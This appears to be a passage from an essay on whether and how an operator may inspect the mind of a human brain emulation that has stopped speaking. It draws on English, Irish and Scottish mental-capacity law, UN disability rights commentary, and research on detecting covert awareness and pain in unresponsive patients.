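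The buttons are harder to interpret. An operator could cite her four requests for help to justify an inspection, or her nine refusals to avoid the trouble of one. She may be pressing the buttons at random. Staff could check by swapping their positions, or by offering something small and specific, such as a visit or some music, and seeing whether she takes it. Even a real plea for help would not be a request for an inspection, since she may want company, a doctor's advice, or someone to fix the heating in the flat.

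An operator might also tamper with the evidence. A care-home manager could destroy a letter in which a resident refused something, but the resident might remember writing it. The operator keeps the emulation's letters and her memories on the same computers and could change both. If she writes down her wishes, somebody outside the company should hold a copy.

### Whether the original speaks for her

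Much of what anyone knows about an emulation will date from before the scan. Suppose the woman who was scanned had refused all her life to see a therapist and had told her sister that her thoughts were nobody's business, but had also signed the operator's form, which included a line agreeing to "welfare monitoring". Neither the Act nor the judgments deal with a person who has been copied.

If the emulation is the same person as the woman who was scanned, the wishes that woman held before the scan are the emulation's own past wishes, and the Act's wording applies to them directly. If the emulation is a new person who inherited the woman's memories, those wishes are someone else's, but they are still excellent evidence of the values the emulation started with. The operator usually does not have to decide which view is right, because on either view the woman's wishes inform the decision without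 controlling it.

How much the original's views help depends on how far the emulation has diverged from her. Hale warned that even where a court knows what a patient used to think, his views "might well have changed" under the strain of his present situation. Mr James had been in hospital for seven months. The emulation has had to get used to being software, and if the operator started her six weeks ago, she has lived more than eleven years since the scan. When the original said her thoughts were nobody's business, she was thinking of therapists and inquisitive relatives. The emulation has spent years knowing that strangers could read her thoughts, and may have become more guarded or stopped caring.

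The emulation's conduct since the scan is the best guide to which of the original's values have lasted. If she still draws the curtains and avoids personal questions, the remark to her sister shows that the habit is old and deep. If she has been chatting freely to the staff about her marriage for ten years, the remark is out of date. The signed form is the weakest evidence, because the operator wrote it and the original had to accept it to get the scan.

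The question of identity does matter if the original left a formal advance refusal, of the kind that binds doctors under the Act. Suppose the original wrote, "Nobody is ever to read my emulation's mind." If she and the emulation are the same person, the operator has good reason to treat the instruction as binding. If they are different people, she has tried to bind another adult, but a person can make an advance decision only for herself. The safest course would be to show the emulation the instruction soon after she first wakes, while she can still decide, and let her adopt, change or reject it.

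A gentler scan might leave the original alive. She would then resemble a sister who had shared all of the emulation's experiences up to the scan and none since. Staff should ask for her opinion, but she could not consent for the emulation. An inspection could also expose the original's own memories from before the scan. The emulation might care about that, and this concern would count in judging the emulation's best interests. Hale noted that the Law Commission thought the factors a person would consider might include "altruistic sentiments and concern for others".

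### Whom to ask when only the operator knows her

The final step is to consult other people, where practicable and appropriate. The Act lists anyone the person has named for the purpose, anyone caring for her or interested in her welfare, anyone she has appointed to decide for her under a lasting power of attorney, and any deputy appointed by the court. The decision-maker must take into account their views on her best interests, particularly on what she would want. Mr James's family, for example, knew he had been determined to beat cancer and believed he would feel the same about his latest illness.

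This arrangement works badly if everyone who has met the emulation works for the operator, because an operator that consults them is largely consulting itself. Mr B was almost as isolated. He had no next of kin, and nobody had ever visited him in hospital, so much of what Jackson knew about him came from Mr B himself and from paid staff, including the care coordinator who called him "fiercely independent". An employee's knowledge of a person can therefore be valuable, but Jackson did not work for the hospital, and Mr B had his own representative in court.

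Someone from outside the company could interview the emulation's staff separately and in confidence, and record where they disagree. The most useful witness may be a junior employee who plays cards with the emulation. She may also have friends among other emulations. The original's sister could describe her as she was before the scan, although some relatives will be grieving for the woman who died and may regard the emulation as an impostor. Asking them would also reveal that she has stopped speaking, which she might have wanted to keep private.

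The Act has a simpler solution, which is to have her name somebody in advance. The operator should invite her to do so when it first starts her and every few years after that, since her friendships will change.

### Weighing benefits against burdens

Judges often list the considerations on each side. In Mr James's case the lawyers agreed on five points in favour of treatment and four against. Jackson listed four in favour of amputating Mr B's foot and nine against. He did not decide by counting them, since one of the four was that Mr B would soon die without the amputation.

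The list did bring out burdens that a purely medical assessment might have missed. Doctors would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance. He would never have lived in his own home again, and the missing foot would have kept reminding him that others had overruled him. Jackson wrote that "there is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them", and he thought enforced surgery would be the latter.

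A similar list for the woman in the flat might begin with these points in favour of an inspection:

- She may be suffering badly and unable to explain it, and any delay is far longer for her than for the staff.
- A reading might reveal a fault that engineers could repair.
- She has pressed "help" four times.

Against it:

- She has pressed "leave me alone" nine times, and when she was well she found the idea of an inspection revolting.
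- A reading would expose thoughts and memories that have nothing to do with her silence.
- It might be mistaken, or might show distress that nobody knows how to relieve.
- She will learn about it when she recovers, and may stop trusting the only people she can talk to.

The Act makes her beliefs and values relevant whether or not it hurts her when somebody disregards them. An operator therefore could not dismiss these burdens by arguing that the last disappears if nobody tells her and that she will not feel the others. A woman under anaesthetic would not feel a stranger examining her, but she would still have every reason to object to it.

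On these facts, reading everything would be hard to defend. Her settled opinion was against it, and finding a broken component does not require a full record of her thoughts. Reading only for signs of a repairable fault is much easier to defend, because it is most likely to help her and exposes little of what she wanted to keep private. The answer could change if new evidence suggested that she was in agony and that somebody could stop it.

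### Will and preferences instead of best interests

The main objection to this procedure is that nobody should decide what is good for another adult. Article 12 of the United Nations disability convention guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, took the view in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that the best-interests principle does not comply with Article 12 for adults. The committee has not softened its position since, and its 2025 recommendations to North Korea still invoked the comment (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

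The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights. It holds that people differ in the skill but all have the same rights, so a person who decides badly should get support and still make the decision herself. It objects to tests like the Act's because they are applied to disabled people in particular, and because they presume that an assessor can accurately judge "the inner-workings of the human mind". If significant efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, it says, those around her should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

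The two standards will often lead to the same decision, but they differ when a person's wishes are fairly clear and seem bad for her. Suppose all the evidence suggests that the woman would refuse an inspection, but the operator is convinced it would help her. The Act would let the operator weigh her wishes against the benefit and go ahead, while the committee's standard would not allow the inspection.

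The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also warns about institutions whose directors hold the residents' legal powers, because this puts "all power and control over the person in the hands of the institution". An emulation's operator fits this description more closely than any care home does.

Judgments such as Jackson's have brought English law closer to the committee's position. The Law Commission had proposed going further by presuming that a person's wishes decide the matter unless there is good reason to depart from them. Jackson thought this would only start a new argument about what counted as a good reason.

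Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 was the first Irish legislation to use the phrase "will and preferences", and its drafters deliberately left out "best interests", according to Murray's *A practitioner's guide to the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*. Lavelle Partners' *The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* says the Act came into effect in April 2023. Anyone who intervenes must, as far as practicable, give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences where these can reasonably be ascertained. But section 8, in the Law Reform Commission's text of the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, also requires the intervener to act "for the benefit of the relevant person". The Act does not explain what to do when the person's preferences conflict with her benefit. The courts have had little time to work this out; Mental Capacity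 Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) dates only from November.

Scotland had already avoided the phrase "best interests" in its *Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000*. The Act's official notes describe best interests as a concept from the law on children that is too protective for adults and would give no particular weight to the person's own views. That criticism fits the English Act less well, since section 4 expressly requires decision-makers to consider those views. Under section 1 of the Scottish Act, nobody may intervene in an adult's affairs unless satisfied that doing so will benefit her and that she could not reasonably get the benefit without it. Anyone who intervenes must also take account of her wishes, which is a weaker duty than the Irish one to give effect to them.

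Scots law may soon give more weight to an adult's will and preferences. The Scottish Government's *Adults with Incapacity Reform Expert Working Group minutes* (2026) show that the group agreed in January that these should usually take priority over other people's views, with precautions against undue influence. The group is due to contribute to proposals for legislation by June 2027, according to the government's *Adults with incapacity reform* page.

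### When there is no will to find

Defenders of best interests reply that some decisions must be made even when nobody can discover what the person wants. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026) discusses a recent case about whether to continue artificially feeding a profoundly disabled woman of 60. If a patient has never been able to form an opinion about such treatment, there is none to interpret, but her doctors must still either continue or stop.

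The committee would answer that professionals give up too soon. It insists that everyone should have support in making decisions, even a person whose way of communicating is "understood by very few people". This is a fair criticism of many assessments, but it cannot apply to every case. An emulation from a badly flawed scan might never have given a sign that anyone could understand, and an emulated mouse has no opinion about inspections.

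There is also some danger in describing every decision as an interpretation of somebody's will, because an operator that says it has interpreted an emulation's will may pass its own decision off as hers. An operator that inspects her "in her best interests" at least admits that the judgment is its own, and others can challenge it.

The two standards can cover different cases. If an emulation has left good evidence of her wishes, as the woman in the flat has, the operator should follow them unless it has a very strong reason not to. If there is no evidence, the operator has to decide by what would benefit her. The Scottish wording is a better model than the English for those cases, because it requires anyone who wants to intervene to be satisfied that the intervention will do some good.

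### Preferences she has never expressed

When a patient cannot speak, the people deciding for her can learn her wishes only from her papers, her habits and her friends. An emulated woman's operator can always go further and search her neural states, which may contain preferences she has never mentioned to anybody, such as a longing to see her sister or a wish to be switched off.

This is a particular problem for the committee's standard, which permits a "best interpretation" only after significant efforts to discover the person's actual will. An operator could argue that it has not made a significant effort until it has read her brain. It might even claim that respect for her autonomy required an inspection. The English Act leaves a similar opening, since it requires decision-makers to consider any wishes that are "reasonably ascertainable". But the argument for reading her brain is weaker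 under the Act, because the decision depends less on her will. Her wishes are one consideration among several, so the operator can know enough to decide without knowing all of them.

The argument fails because what an operator finds in somebody's brain is not necessarily her will. People have impulses they would disown, wishes that last for a minute, and wishes they keep to themselves on purpose. A woman who has missed her sister for eleven years without asking for her may have decided not to ask. If the staff read the longing and arrange a visit, they overrule that decision in the name of her preferences. Reading her brain to learn whether she minds being read would be as circular as reading it to learn whether she may refuse.

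The Scottish Act suggests where to draw the line. It requires people to take account of an adult's wishes as far as they can ascertain them by any means of communication, "whether human or by mechanical aid", and it allows for aids that interpret. Communication requires someone who is trying to communicate, so a neural readout would qualify only if it picked up such an attempt. If the woman tries to say "no" and a fault stops the word, software that detects the attempt and prints it is a speech aid. Staff could also agree on a signal with her while she is well, such as picturing the front door for yes and the window for no, and then read only that signal. In both cases she chooses what to tell them, which she could not do if a program searched her memories for her opinions.

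Irish law also requires an intervener to seek only information reasonably required for the decision, use it only for that purpose, and dispose of it safely once it is no longer needed. The committee likewise wants supporters to respect privacy fully, and complains that substitute decision-makers usually gain access to a wide range of personal information. These limits would help, but "reasonably required" can be read broadly. An operator that had to follow an emulation's preferences could claim that it needs to know all of them. Rules for emulations would therefore also need to forbid inspecting an emulation merely to find out what she prefers.

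Staff may still discover preferences by accident. Suppose they have good reason to search for a fault and, while doing so, learn that she longs to see her sister. They cannot forget it, and it might be unkind to do nothing. They should tell her what they saw as soon as she can understand it, and ask whether she wants them to act on it.

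## Keeping the inspection to the emulation's own benefit

Suppose the operator decides to inspect the woman for signs of a repairable fault, which was the easiest inspection to defend as in her best interests. Other people in the company soon hear about it. The security team wants to check whether she has been probing the company's network. The designers of the virtual flats want to know which rooms calm their residents, and a research group wants its first data from an emulation that has stopped speaking. The same readout would serve all of them, and sending each a copy would take almost no effort.

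Under the Act, whether someone may do something to a person who cannot consent depends on the purpose. Caring for her requires little formality, but research on her requires a committee's approval and must stay within strict limits.

### What counts as care

The defence in section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which lets a carer look in at night, covers only acts "in connection with the care or treatment" of another person. The carer must first take reasonable steps to check whether the person has capacity, and must reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. The carer is then in the same legal position as if the person had been able to consent and had done so.

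The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* list some of the liabilities this removes, including civil claims for battery, false imprisonment and breach of confidence, and prosecution for assault or theft. Breach of confidence is the liability closest to what an inspection risks. A nurse who opens a confused patient's diary to find out which pills she has taken does her no physical harm, but may read much that the patient meant to keep private.

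The defence stands in for consent, so it covers no more than consent would have covered. A woman who lets a plumber in to mend the boiler has not agreed to let him photograph her bedroom. Similarly, an operator with good reason to look for a fault has no permission to read whatever else might be useful.

A security check may benefit the emulation or someone else. If an intruder may have altered her memories, looking for the damage protects her, whereas checking whether she has been trying to get into the company's accounts protects the company. Both checks might involve reading exactly the same values, so the operator has to classify them by who benefits.

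Collecting product data is harder to present as care, though an operator might argue that better flats would benefit her too. A care home could make the same argument for filming its residents in the bath to design a better bathroom. Because she would be exposed immediately for a small and distant share of the improvement, nobody could reasonably believe that collecting the data was in her best interests.

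Mixed motives do not defeat the defence by themselves. A care home that fits door sensors may save money on night staff, and the sensors can still be in the residents' best interests. The second purpose becomes a problem when it enlarges the intrusion. An operator can check for this by working out what it would read if care were the only purpose. If engineers need ten minutes of signals from the speech areas, but the plan covers the entire brain for a day because the research group asked for it, section 5 supports only the ten minutes. The Act does not state this test, but it follows from the requirement that whatever is done be in the person's best interests.

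The carer must also hold the belief at the time of acting. An operator that read her for product data and found a treatable fault by chance could not claim afterwards that it had been caring for her. A reading done for her benefit may have been proper even if it found nothing.

Engineers might want to try a repair on a copy of her first. That would be safer for her, but the copy would be another woman with the same distress and inability to consent, so the experiment would have to be in the copy's best interests too. Section 5 does not authorise using one person for the care of another.

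### Which research needs approval

Scientists have to use sections 30 to 34 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, except in drug trials, which have their own regulations. Under section 30, intrusive research on a person who lacks capacity to consent to it is unlawful unless it belongs to an approved project and follows further safeguards. Research counts as intrusive if it would be unlawful to do it to a capable person without her consent. Lancaster University's *Involving adults who lack capacity in research* (2025) gives interviews, observation and the processing of personal data as examples.

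The rule exists to protect people who cannot refuse for themselves. For emulations, it should therefore cover any research that would wrong a capable emulation who had not agreed to it, including reading her neural states for science. The definition, read literally, would exempt every emulation, because English law does not forbid a company to read its own computers.

The operator might try to avoid the rules by removing her name. Lancaster University does not count research as intrusive if it uses only anonymised data that somebody has already collected for another reason. The Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act*, guidance from the body that oversees health research in England, makes a similar allowance for the results of DNA analysis if the researcher cannot identify the person and the project has ethical approval. Average figures from a thousand emulations might well be anonymous,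 but a full neural state contains its owner's name, address and memories of her wedding day, and anyone who loaded it onto a computer could ask her who she was.

The Health Research Authority's *Compliance with national legislation regarding Adults unable to consent* explains that in England and Wales, a research ethics committee recognised by the health authority must approve the research. The committee must first be satisfied that the research concerns a condition affecting the person, or the treatment of that condition. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* define this as a condition that causes or contributes to an impairment or disturbance of the person's mind or brain, or may do so. Being an emulation is not such a condition, so researchers could not use an emulated person to study how emulations recognise faces. They could use her to study why emulations from her scanner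 fall silent.

The committee also needs reasonable grounds to believe that a study confined to people who can consent would be less effective. If emulations that can consent could answer the question equally well, the researchers have to ask them instead.

### Research for her benefit and research for knowledge

A project that meets those conditions must also follow one of two routes in section 31 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. On the first, the research must have the potential to benefit the person without imposing a burden disproportionate to that benefit. For example, researchers might try an untested method for tracing lost speech that could restore hers. Her loss of privacy would count as part of the burden, but this route sets no fixed limit on it. Even a full readout could be allowed if she seemed to be in great distress and nothing narrower could locate the cause.

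The second route allows research that offers her nothing. It must aim at knowledge of the causes or treatment of her condition or a similar one, or of how to care for people who have it. In return, there must be reasonable grounds for believing that:

- the risk to her is likely to be negligible;
- nothing the researchers do will interfere significantly with her freedom of action or privacy;
- nothing they do will be unduly invasive or restrictive.

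A full readout that researchers could examine would fail on both privacy and risk. It would expose her marriage, her fears and everything she has ever decided not to mention, which is a significant interference with privacy. The risk is more than negligible because a thief who got the file could run a second copy of her.

Inspecting her states can give researchers new information about her, even though the company already stores those states in order to run her. Similarly, a researcher who opens a patient's record learns new things about the patient, even though the hospital already stores the record.

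A better argument is that nobody needs to look at the readout. A program could go through the full state, calculate how often the cells in one region fire, and discard everything else. The computer constantly goes through her full state to keep her running, so her privacy depends on what people can learn from it. They could learn little more about her private life from a single firing rate than from a pulse reading. The committee might approve a project of this kind if it had checked that the program kept nothing else and that nobody could infer her thoughts from the figures.

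This limit could prevent researchers from helping other emulations. If sudden silence were a common disease of emulations, one full readout might reveal the cause and spare thousands of others. Section 33 nevertheless requires researchers to assume that the person's interests outweigh those of science and society. Without that rule, people who cannot refuse would be the easiest subjects to recruit. Healthy emulations could still volunteer for readouts, but this would not help if only the silent ones had the fault. In that case, researchers who wanted a full readout would have to design a study that might help the emulation they read.

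### Consultation and the duty to stop

Even after a project is approved, section 32 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires researchers to look for someone to consult about whether this particular woman should take part. That person must care for her or take an interest in her welfare, other than professionally or for pay. This excludes the junior employee who plays cards with her, but the researchers could consult the original's sister or another emulation. If there is nobody, they nominate a person with no connection to the project. For an emulation, that person should have no connection to the company either, because the operator has a conflict of interest.

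The researchers ask this person, the consultee, whether she should take part and what she would probably want. If the consultee thinks she would probably decline, they must leave her out, or withdraw her if she has already started. In a best-interests decision about her care, the same opinion would be one of several considerations.

Her own behaviour also carries more weight in research. Researchers may not do anything she appears to object to, unless they mean to protect her from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort. They may not go against her advance decisions, or any other statement they know she has made and not withdrawn. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the project, they must withdraw her without delay, but treatment she has been receiving through it may continue if stopping would seriously endanger her health.

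These rules would probably keep the woman in the flat out of the study. She has pressed "leave me alone" nine times, which looks like an objection even if nobody can tell how much she understood. The exception for preventing harm might allow researchers to override that objection, but it does not apply to earlier statements, and when she was well she called the idea of an inspection revolting. Her joking about it afterwards hardly counts as withdrawing that statement.

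A person can object only to what she notices, and an emulation feels nothing when somebody reads her. The operator would therefore have to make research visible to her. It could put a lamp in the flat that lights up during every research reading. The "leave me alone" button could end the reading automatically, because waiting for staff to respond would take too long at her speed.

Section 32 lets researchers act before consulting anybody if the woman urgently needs treatment and the research is urgent too. They must get the agreement of a doctor outside the project or, if there is no time for that, follow a procedure the committee approved beforehand. Almost everything is urgent at her speed, since she would wait more than eight years if the sister took a month to answer a letter. The operator should find a consultee while the woman is well, preferably one who can answer at her pace, so that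 the exception doesn't become the usual practice.

She might also have consented to a study and then lost capacity before it ended. Section 34 covers this only for projects that began before the research rules came into force. It allows regulations to let such research continue with information the researchers obtained before the person lost capacity. The same distinction would suit emulations, so a study could keep the readings she had agreed to but would have to go through the full procedure before taking new ones.

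### Reading her to protect other people

The security team may have a more serious worry than its accounts, such as a suspicion that the emulation is planning to shut down the computer her neighbours run on. Reading her might save them, but it would not be for her benefit.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty and public protection post-AGNI* (2026) describes the Court of Protection's October judgment in *ZZ (No. 2)*, which concerned a man whose carers restricted him largely for other people's safety. ZZ has several impairments and presents significant risks to others. Staff supervised his movements, monitored his communications, controlled his relationships and severely restricted his use of technology. Judge Burrows had little hesitation in finding that these arrangements deprived him of his liberty.

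Part of the reason was that many of the restrictions existed because of the danger ZZ posed. The judge observed that "Their purpose is not solely to provide care and support." He could not regard them as relatively normal for somebody in ZZ's circumstances. The court had to decide separately whether the public interest justified them.

The judgment has limited weight as a precedent. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) notes that the vast majority of decisions since the Supreme Court's June ruling on confinement depend on their own facts and do not bind other courts. ZZ's case was also about confinement and involved no proposal to inspect his mind.

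Still, it supports treating observation differently when its purpose changes. Staff who read a man's messages to protect him from fraudsters are looking after him. If they read the same messages to protect strangers from him, they are also acting as guards. By analogy, an operator's permission to care for an emulation should not allow it to inspect her for the public's safety. For that, the operator would need evidence of a particular danger and authority from someone entitled to weigh her rights against other people's safety.

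The operator could answer that stopping her would also be good for her, since it would spare her guilt and punishment. This is sometimes true in care, as when a carer protects both a confused man and a stranger by stopping him from hitting the stranger. But if her punishment would be the operator pausing or deleting her, the operator would be justifying the inspection by a harm it intended to inflict itself.

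### Separating the purposes

Before anyone inspects her, the operator should record each purpose and who requested it, then check whether there is authority to inspect her for that purpose alone. The table applies the Act's distinctions to requests the operator might receive, assuming that the woman lacks capacity for now.

| Purpose | Authority needed | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fault that distresses her | A best-interests decision | The signals needed to find the fault |
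| Research that might help her | Ethics approval and consultation, with the duty to stop if she objects | A burden in proportion to the possible benefit |
| Research for knowledge alone | The same | Narrow measurements, with negligible risk and no significant loss of privacy |
| Protecting the company or the public | A separate power, outside care and research | Evidence about a particular danger |
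| Improving products | Her own consent, once she can give it | Whatever she agrees to |

If a purpose has no authority, the operator drops it and reduces the readout accordingly. Serving both care and research does not justify a reading that goes beyond what care requires and that no ethics committee has approved. Others can also check the written record. Under the government's draft *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice*, people carrying out approved research must be able to explain any departure from its guidance, and an operator should likewise be able to explain why it read each value.

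Reusing the data is a new act, so the authority for the original reading does not cover it. Once the repair works, engineers should delete the readings and keep a log of what they read, so she can find out later. If the research group badly wants the data, somebody outside the company could hold it under seal until she recovers and can decide, and destroy it on a fixed date if she does not. The ban also has to cover anything people make from the readings. If the designers used the readings to train software, deleting them would not remove what the software had learned.

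An absolute ban would be too strict if the engineers, while looking for the fault, came across a plan to shut down the neighbours' computer that evening. Doctors in England may break a patient's confidence to prevent serious harm, and the engineers should likewise be free to warn whoever can stop the plan, passing on no more than the warning requires. But the security team could not ask them in advance to look for anything suspicious, because searching for threats would then be one of the purposes of the reading and would need its own authority before the engineers began.

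## Checking whether the reading can detect suffering

The engineers may now look only for faults that distress the woman in the flat. To do this, they need a way to recognise distress in her neural states. A program that can't recognise it would take away some of her privacy without benefiting her. Section 5 requires a reasonable belief that the inspection is in her best interests, which would be hard to justify if the detector had no record of working.

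No detector has been shown to work on human emulations, because no human emulations exist. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have spent twenty years trying to read awareness and pain from the brains of people who cannot speak.

### Hidden awareness in unresponsive patients

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which a patient is awake but shows no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house for 30 seconds at a time while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner tracked blood flow in her brain as a guide to neural activity. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, the appropriate areas became active each time and went quiet when the researchers told her to relax. Healthy volunteers' scans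 looked the same. Owen's team concluded that she understood the instructions and was choosing to follow them.

Critics suggested that hearing the instructions might activate these areas automatically. Brains can do a lot of speech processing unconsciously, and *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts patients whose brains process language without evidence of conscious processing in a separate category. According to *Is the “Minimally Conscious State” Patient Minimally Self-Aware?*, the researchers answered that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds, whereas an automatic reaction should fade. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) maintained in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that awareness was still the simplest explanation.

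Monti and colleagues tried the same tasks with 54 patients in 2010, and five succeeded. One of them went on to answer yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining a movement or a place. Papers differ on how many of the five were truly vegetative. *Residual Cognitive Capacities* counts four, and *Consensus on covert awareness* counts two, probably because of closer examination at the bedside. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, notes that at least one of the patients showed signs of awareness when doctors tested more rigorously without a scanner.

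The largest study so far is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). Six centres tested 353 adults with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded on at least one test. The other 112 patients provide a useful check on the method, because their visible responses showed that they could follow instructions. Of these, 69 (62%) showed no response on the tests.

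The tests miss so many people partly because they are demanding. A patient who can squeeze a nurse's hand once may be unable to keep imagining tennis for several minutes. The centres had also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, and patients' alertness varies from hour to hour. Even healthy volunteers did not always produce a detectable response; in the centres' earlier studies, between 70% and 100% did. The two methods hardly agreed, and the share of unresponsive patients found to be following commands ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

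A blank scan is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. For example, if 50 of 100 unresponsive patients are aware, a test that detects 38% of aware patients and gives no false positives would detect 19 and miss 31. Nearly two in five of the 81 patients with blank scans would then be aware. Hawkins describes a woman who failed an fMRI test of this kind and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

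An operator who finds no sign of awareness in an emulation should be at least as cautious, because these tests also depend on cooperation. If staff asked the woman in the flat to imagine playing tennis, she might decline.

Newer work tries to give patients a way to communicate. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes a Columbia University study of 41 unresponsive patients, most of whom had suffered a severe brain injury only days earlier. They heard a beeping tone, and a recorded voice asked them to change the tone's frequency by trying to open and close their hands. After brief training, about one in three could do this through ordinary EEG electrodes. The researchers hope patients will eventually be able to report pain or hunger this way. An emulation could also use such a system, which would detect only what she was trying to say.

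### Responses to commands that nobody gave

Detectors can also find awareness that isn't there. Young, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Consciousness*, proposed checking for this by running the analysis on recordings in which nobody asked the patient to do anything. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran this check on ten published EEG methods. Three of them found a "response" in 14% to 23% of patients, and in 12% to 27% of people who were in a coma a day after cardiac arrest. The other seven gave few false positives.

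Repeating the test made it even less reliable. One method flagged 14.1% of patients on a single recording, but 62.9% had at least one positive result when the researchers allowed seven recordings. A relative or a conscientious operator would naturally want to try again after a negative result, and would eventually get a positive one from almost anybody.

Gorenshtein and colleagues caution that these are not the error rates doctors would see in patients who hear commands and fail to follow them. They also had to rebuild most of the methods from published descriptions. But their study shows that some of the errors are avoidable. Correcting a statistical mistake in one of the three methods cut its false positive rate from 22.9% to 0.8% in new patients. A version tested on stroke patients still detected 93.4% of the sessions in which the patients imagined movements.

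### Brain and face as measures of pain

Following a command shows that somebody is aware, but says nothing about how she feels. For that, the most relevant research concerns pain.

Tor Wager and colleagues published the best-known brain measure of pain, the neurologic pain signature, in 2013. It is a pattern of fMRI activity across several brain regions, and software scores how strongly it appears in a new scan. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* summarises the four studies behind it. The score distinguished bodily pain from harmless warmth, from the anticipation or memory of pain, and from distress at images linked to social rejection, in 90% to 100% of participants. It tracked people's own ratings more closely than it tracked the strength of the stimulus, and the opioid remifentanil reduced it substantially.

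Later results were good but less impressive. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied the signature to 18 studies of 15 people each. Six studies caused pain by heat, pressure or rectal stimulation, and twelve involved mental effort or unpleasant emotion. The signature detected 73% of the painful cases (its sensitivity) and correctly identified 92% of the painless cases as painless (its specificity).

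A test for physical pain should not respond to heartbreak, and this one mostly doesn't. An operator who ran it on an emulation in despair over her sister would probably get a low score and might wrongly conclude that she was not suffering.

The brain also reacts strongly to anything that grabs attention. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* points out that a painful laser pulse and an equally striking sound or touch produce very similar EEG and fMRI responses. Electrodes inside the insula, a region many researchers have linked to pain, also record similar responses to both kinds of stimulus. Some subtler features, such as a burst of fast gamma rhythms, may be more specific to pain.

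A surgical team can use an unspecific signal because the team knows what is happening to the patient. The developers of a pain monitor for anaesthetised patients concede in *Machines, mathematics, and modules* that the brain signal they measure is not specific to pain, but they consider it a good substitute. If the signal rises as the surgeon cuts, pain is a sensible guess. Nothing comparable is happening to the woman in the flat, so if the same signal rose in her, staff would have much less evidence that she was in pain.

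Carers of people with advanced dementia mostly rely on what they can see and hear. On the PAINAD scale, a nurse scores the person's breathing, moans, facial expression and body language, and how easily the person can be comforted. The PainChek app uses a phone's camera to find facial movements associated with pain and combines them with a checklist the carer fills in. Cameras may also detect movements that people miss, since *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* reports small deliberate movements in patients who had seemed unable to respond.

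Facial expressions and brain signatures measure somewhat different things. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, researchers applied painful heat to healthy volunteers in a scanner and found that existing brain signatures of pain could not predict their facial expressions. A new signature, trained on the expressions, overlapped little or not at all with the older ones. If an emulation's virtual face looked calm while her neural score was high, staff could not assume the score was correct. She might be hiding pain, the score might be wrong, or the software that draws her face might be failing to show her pain.

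### What she feels and what would relieve it

An operator who has detected a state still has to work out whether it is unpleasant. A program might find that the emulation's simulated heart is racing and her stress hormones are high, but she could be terrified or enjoying a thriller. To tell which, staff would need to know how she behaves towards the state, for example whether she tries to escape it or chooses it again the next evening. What she has said about similar experiences would also help.

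Relieving an unpleasant state requires different knowledge from detecting it. Doctors know from long experience that opioids relieve many kinds of pain, and the fall in the pain signature under remifentanil is consistent with this. Nobody has treated despair in an emulation. The operator may be able to see exactly which simulated cells are active when she is miserable, and could turn them down. But that might dull her affection for her sister as well as her grief, and she might prefer to keep grieving.

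Hawkins, who looks after patients with severe brain injuries, argues that their suffering goes well beyond physical pain to include fear, isolation and the loss of any say in their lives. She thinks doctors should strongly consider pain relief even without proof of pain, but must weigh it against keeping the patient alert enough to recover. Comfortable surroundings, music and the voices of people they love carry less risk. These may help unresponsive patients, and the woman in the flat, without anyone having to pass a scan first.

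Looking for a broken component avoids much of this difficulty. If the part of the model that drives speech has stopped passing on signals, engineers can find the break by comparing that part with how it worked last month. Losing her voice harms her whatever she is feeling, so they can repair the fault without first deciding whether she is sad. This type of inspection depends least on reading her emotions, and it was also the easiest to justify on other grounds.

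### What perfect data would leave unsolved

Hospital researchers work with poor signals. Blood flow lags seconds behind neural activity, the skull blurs the EEG, and patients move. Bodien and colleagues left out 16 people because nobody could interpret their recordings. The operator of an emulation can instead read the exact value of every simulated cell at every moment. This would probably improve detection, because the patterns that separate pain from surprise may be too fine for any scanner to pick up.

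The values read from an emulation come without labels, so researchers would have to find out which patterns of numbers go with misery. They can link brain patterns to pain in humans because volunteers say how much something hurts. A detector for emulations would have to learn from reports too, so it could not be more trustworthy than those reports. It would also be hardest to check in emulations that have stopped reporting, which are the ones that need it most.

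Two competent analysts may get very different answers from identical data. Gorenshtein and colleagues tested several methods, including the entry test for a training programme in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026). They built the test from the publication, then had it built again from the same text without reference to the first version. On the same recordings, all made without commands, one version found a response in 26.5% and the other in 96.0%. Most of the gap came from one choice that the publication had not specified, so better electrodes would not have closed it.

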